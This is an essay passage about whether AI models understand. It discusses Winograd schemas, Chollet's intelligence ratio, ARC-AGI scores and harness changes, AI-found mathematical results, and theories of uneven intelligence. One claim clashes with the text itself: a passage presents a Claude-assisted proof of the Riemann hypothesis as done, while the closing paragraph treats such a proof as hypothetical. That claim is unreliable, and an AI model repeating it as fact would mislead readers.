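The critics had objected to the challenge before any machine passed it, so the charge of moving goalposts doesn't fit this case. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter predicted in an email to Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, that the challenge would inspire clever tricks without addressing the problem of understanding. In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others suggested requiring programs to explain their answers. Davis later accepted the criticism in a paper with Kocijan and others. They concluded that the schemas were easy for people and easy to mark, but not an adequate test of common sense. They describe their mistake as assuming that a machine must solve the problem the way people do.

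It is reasonable to drop a test when someone shows how a system can pass it without the ability it is meant to measure, but not merely because a machine has passed. Kocijan and colleagues suggested in 2022 that better tests might ask a system to answer open questions about a long document or carry out a new task from verbal instructions. Models now do both routinely, so someone who still denies that models have common sense needs evidence, as specific as the sports car example, that they can do these tasks without it.

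### Learning speed as a measure

A designer can always build a system for one test, whatever the test is. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a way round this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argued that skill alone says little about intelligence, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce high skill at almost any task. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts the idea as a ratio, roughly

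intelligence = speed of learning new skills / (experience + knowledge + built-in structure)

Chollet's own definition also takes into account how hard it is to generalise from what the system already knows to the new tasks, and it covers a range of tasks.

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, so a benchmark of card-playing would give them the same score. One has practised 10 games and the other 10,000, and what each knew beforehand is equivalent to another 90 games. If intelligence is measured as skill divided by the total of practice and prior knowledge, the first program is about a hundred times as intelligent, because its total is 100 games and the second's is 10,090.

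The denominator is hard to measure in practice. Nobody knows how many card games a language model's training text is equivalent to, or how to count what evolution has built into a person. The tests that Chollet later created are therefore designed to keep the denominator small and similar for everyone, rather than to calculate the ratio. They require only the kind of core knowledge that infants have, and they use puzzles that are new to the solver.

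*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, questions whether everything people call intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence. The same doubt applies to understanding. An elderly doctor may learn new skills slowly but still understand anaemia far better than a brilliant new student. Fast learning in a new domain is good evidence that a system has found the domain's structure, but a system that learns slowly may still find it later.

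### Three generations of ARC

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of the coloured-grid puzzles on which Mitchell's group later based ConceptARC. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the test's history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger hardly raised scores until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024.

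ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind. They take people about 300 seconds on average, up from 30. Chollet and colleagues reported in May that o3 scored 3%. According to the foundation, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8% by November 2026.

The test puzzles were secret, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The foundation still suspects that models were prepared indirectly. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the successful reasoning. New puzzles will then resemble some that the model has already practised. As evidence, the foundation cites a session in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC uses, although the prompt contained only digits and no mention of ARC. This shows that the model was familiar with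 ARC, but not that it had practised on puzzles close to those in the test.

Success on ARC doesn't require knowledge of the wider world. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half. Its training data consisted of only about a thousand puzzles, with no information about everyday objects such as cups, yet it solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. It might still rank above a language model with a much higher score by Chollet's ratio, because it had so little experience to draw on.

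ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games on a 64×64 grid. The player can press a few keys and click on cells, but gets no instructions and has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols. Apart from some easy opening levels, they aimed to exclude any that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. The score for each completed level depends on how many actions the model used, compared with a fairly efficient person:

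level score = (human actions / model actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Using fewer actions than the person earns a small, capped bonus, and later levels count for more.

The foundation reports that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games.

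| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz reported a score of 79% in November, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 81.2%.

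### What the adapted setup changed

A program called a harness shows the model each new frame of the game and passes on its move. When OpenAI's engineers looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, they found that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and the short notes accompanying them, but not the plans behind them. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted its oldest part.

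The engineers changed two settings so the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. Its score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the adapted setup used for the later OpenAI scores the same way. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon went from 49.8% to 97.5% with its own adapter.

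The foundation has good reason to be wary of special setups. In an early trial, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built with a few of the public games in mind. On another game it scored 0% with and without the harness. Scores achieved with that kind of help reflect the researchers' ingenuity as much as the model's. But the two settings that OpenAI changed contain no information about any game, and a person who forgot every plan after each move would also play badly. The adapted score is therefore the better guide to what these models can work out. The standard score is still useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, and it shows how well a model manages with only the notes it keeps.

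ARC Prize found that, in these notes, GPT-6 Astra wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. Together, the notes come close to being a world model of the game. A model's explanation of an answer may have little to do with how it found the answer, but these notes are better evidence because, on the standard setup, the model uses them to carry its conclusions from one move to the next. The model also used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

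Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he agrees that the model's ability is impressive but says nobody yet knows how robust it is. He expects many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world.

Developers may also have trained their models on thousands of home-made games like those in ARC-AGI-3, and we can't tell this from the scores. In Chollet's ratio, such practice would count as experience and lower the result. The model's understanding of a particular game would be no less real, just as a chess player who learns a new variant quickly because of years of chess still understands the variant. Scores also depend on engineering. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 75.56%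 on ARC-AGI-3 without internet access. It tested guesses about each game with short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. Frieder credits the result to many separate choices in design and training.

So the first three steps of the argument hold up well for ARC-AGI-3. But the games still differ from everyday life in ways that suit a language model. Nothing moves until the player acts, so the player never has to react quickly, as when catching a cup that slides off a table. A clear signal also marks the end of each level.

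### A counterexample in three variables

In mathematics the problems are not just new to the system, because in some cases no person had managed to solve them. One of the results of 2026 concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It is about maps given by polynomials, such as

F(x, y) = (x + y², y)

This map sends the point (1, 2) to (5, 2). It can be undone, because an output (u, v) must come from y = v and x = u − v². The map that undoes it is also a polynomial map.

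The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches or squashes space near each point. For the map above, it is 1 everywhere. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map can be undone *near* that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a single polynomial map undoes the original map everywhere. This would fail if the map sent two distant points to the same place, much as a ribbon wound twice round a drum overlaps itself even though each short piece lies flat.

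By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A mathematician can check a proposed counterexample by calculating the determinant, seeing that everything but a constant cancels, and confirming that two different points have the same output. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in a post that month that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

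A rough count shows why blind search is hopeless. A polynomial in three variables of degree five or less has 56 coefficients, and a map needs three such polynomials, which makes 168. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, the number of maps would be

3¹⁶⁸ ≈ 10⁸⁰

which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Something has to narrow the search, and only facts about how polynomials and determinants behave could do so.

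Long proofs are also hard to produce by guessing. A model may guess correctly that a conjecture is true, as it may pick the right option in an exam, but a proof has to be right at every step. If each step independently had a 99% chance of being right, a 500-step proof would be entirely right less than 1% of the time. Cues that only tend to go with the right answer, as grass tends to go with cows, are therefore too unreliable for long proofs.

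When a system produces many attempts and keeps the one that passes a check, the checking alone doesn't explain its success. A checker can only reject bad ideas, so the system still has to produce a good one, and for problems like these chance is not a plausible explanation. The number of attempts does matter for reliability, since a model that needs a thousand is less able to distinguish its sound ideas from its unsound ones than a model that needs two.

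In some cases, a person may have contributed part of the idea. The mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Claude on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and readers can't tell from the finished proof who contributed which insight. This is less of a concern for the results that OpenAI's models produced largely by themselves.

### What mathematicians make of it

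Mathematicians have mostly treated the proofs as real achievements. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, a 2022 Fields medalist, on OpenAI's October results: "They have annihilated my field of research." Steven Strogatz of Cornell University described disorientation, exhilaration and "enormous grief" to Thompson. Radiolab's *Math Vs Machine* explores his worry that people may be losing their chance to understand the world for themselves.

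This grief shows that experts see more in the results than clever retrieval. In under four years, Strogatz had watched AI go from failing at basic arithmetic to solving problems that defeat the best mathematicians. But the grief is not evidence that the models understand mathematics, since a machine could put mathematicians out of work without understanding it.

The reactions also raise the question of what a proof is for. Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) records a discussion at that July's International Congress of Mathematicians about what mathematicians value in doing mathematics. One answer is that they want to know *why* something is true, which a correct proof may not explain. A model might also find a correct proof without any general grasp of why it works. Testers could check by asking it to identify which feature of a counterexample keeps the determinant constant, predict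 what breaks if a coefficient changes, and build a different counterexample on the same principle. A model that did all this would satisfy each of the main philosophical accounts of understanding except those that require consciousness or something like it.

The objection that a language model's words lack a proper connection to the world is also weakest in mathematics. People can learn what a strawberry is by seeing one, which a language model has never done, but nobody has seen a three-variable polynomial map. Such a map is completely determined by definitions, and the model has the same definitions as the mathematician.

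### From proofs to pots and pans

The same feature makes success in mathematics a poor guide to performance in other areas. The ARC-AGI-3 paper argues that reasoning models do well in areas where they already have broad knowledge and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Mathematics meets both conditions. During training, an automatic checker can mark millions of attempted proofs without a person reading any of them, but it can't do the same for attempts to comfort a grieving friend or to work out why a patient has stopped taking her iron tablets.

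Kocijan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that AI was more likely to fail conspicuously over a pot knocked off a counter than over whether automata can be conscious. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, Mitchell asks how a system that beats people at advanced mathematics can fail at primary-school problems. She gives the example of Oliver, who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five are a bit small. The answer is 190, because the small kiwis still count. Mitchell reports that researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details like this made all the models they tested do substantially worse. That result is from 2025, so it does not show that the models behind this year's proofs would also do worse.

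In July, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to show how uneven AI abilities can be. It had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines, but scored 7.8% on games that most people pick up in minutes. Much of that gap came from the harness, and a successor closed the rest within two months. AI abilities are uneven, but a single low score reflects only how one model performed in one setup.

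By August, Mitchell was also discussing the mathematical breakthroughs, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and says researchers still lack adequate ways to measure it. The proofs don't refute this view, because a non-human method may work well in mathematics, where only the validity of the proof matters, and still fail in unexpected places where no proof is available.

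### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, offer a theory of this unevenness. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Because there are countless possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them, they reject the idea of a single scale from narrow AI through human-level intelligence to superintelligence. They call AI "strange" because it has superhuman and subhuman abilities in combinations we would not expect in a person, whereas human intelligence is simply familiar to us.

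A bizarre failure on one task, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle, does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions does not show that people lack it. Excellent results on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, also do not show that a system has the other abilities that usually go with such results in people.

The second conclusion is sound, and it applies to the Jacobian counterexample as much as to an IQ test. But it is weaker when a model succeeds at many kinds of task. The same general-purpose models now prove theorems, write software and learn unfamiliar games, and each new kind of success makes it less likely that some narrow trick explains them all.

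The first conclusion applies only to claims about *general* intelligence, not to claims that a system understands a particular thing. If a model with a gold medal in mathematics thinks that small kiwis don't count, the mistake is weak evidence about its mathematics but good evidence about how it reads a story. It also matters whether the system can correct its mistakes. A person who sees two equal lines as different will accept that they are equal after measuring them, so the illusion doesn't show that they misunderstand length. Similarly, a mistake that a model corrects when it checks its work shouldn't count against its understanding, but one that it repeats across ten different wordings should, however strange its intelligence may be.

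If a model proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would be weak evidence that it would suit a clinic that needs to diagnose anaemia. Failing to count the objects in a photograph would also be weak evidence that the model was unsuitable, unless the clinic's work included counting blood cells.
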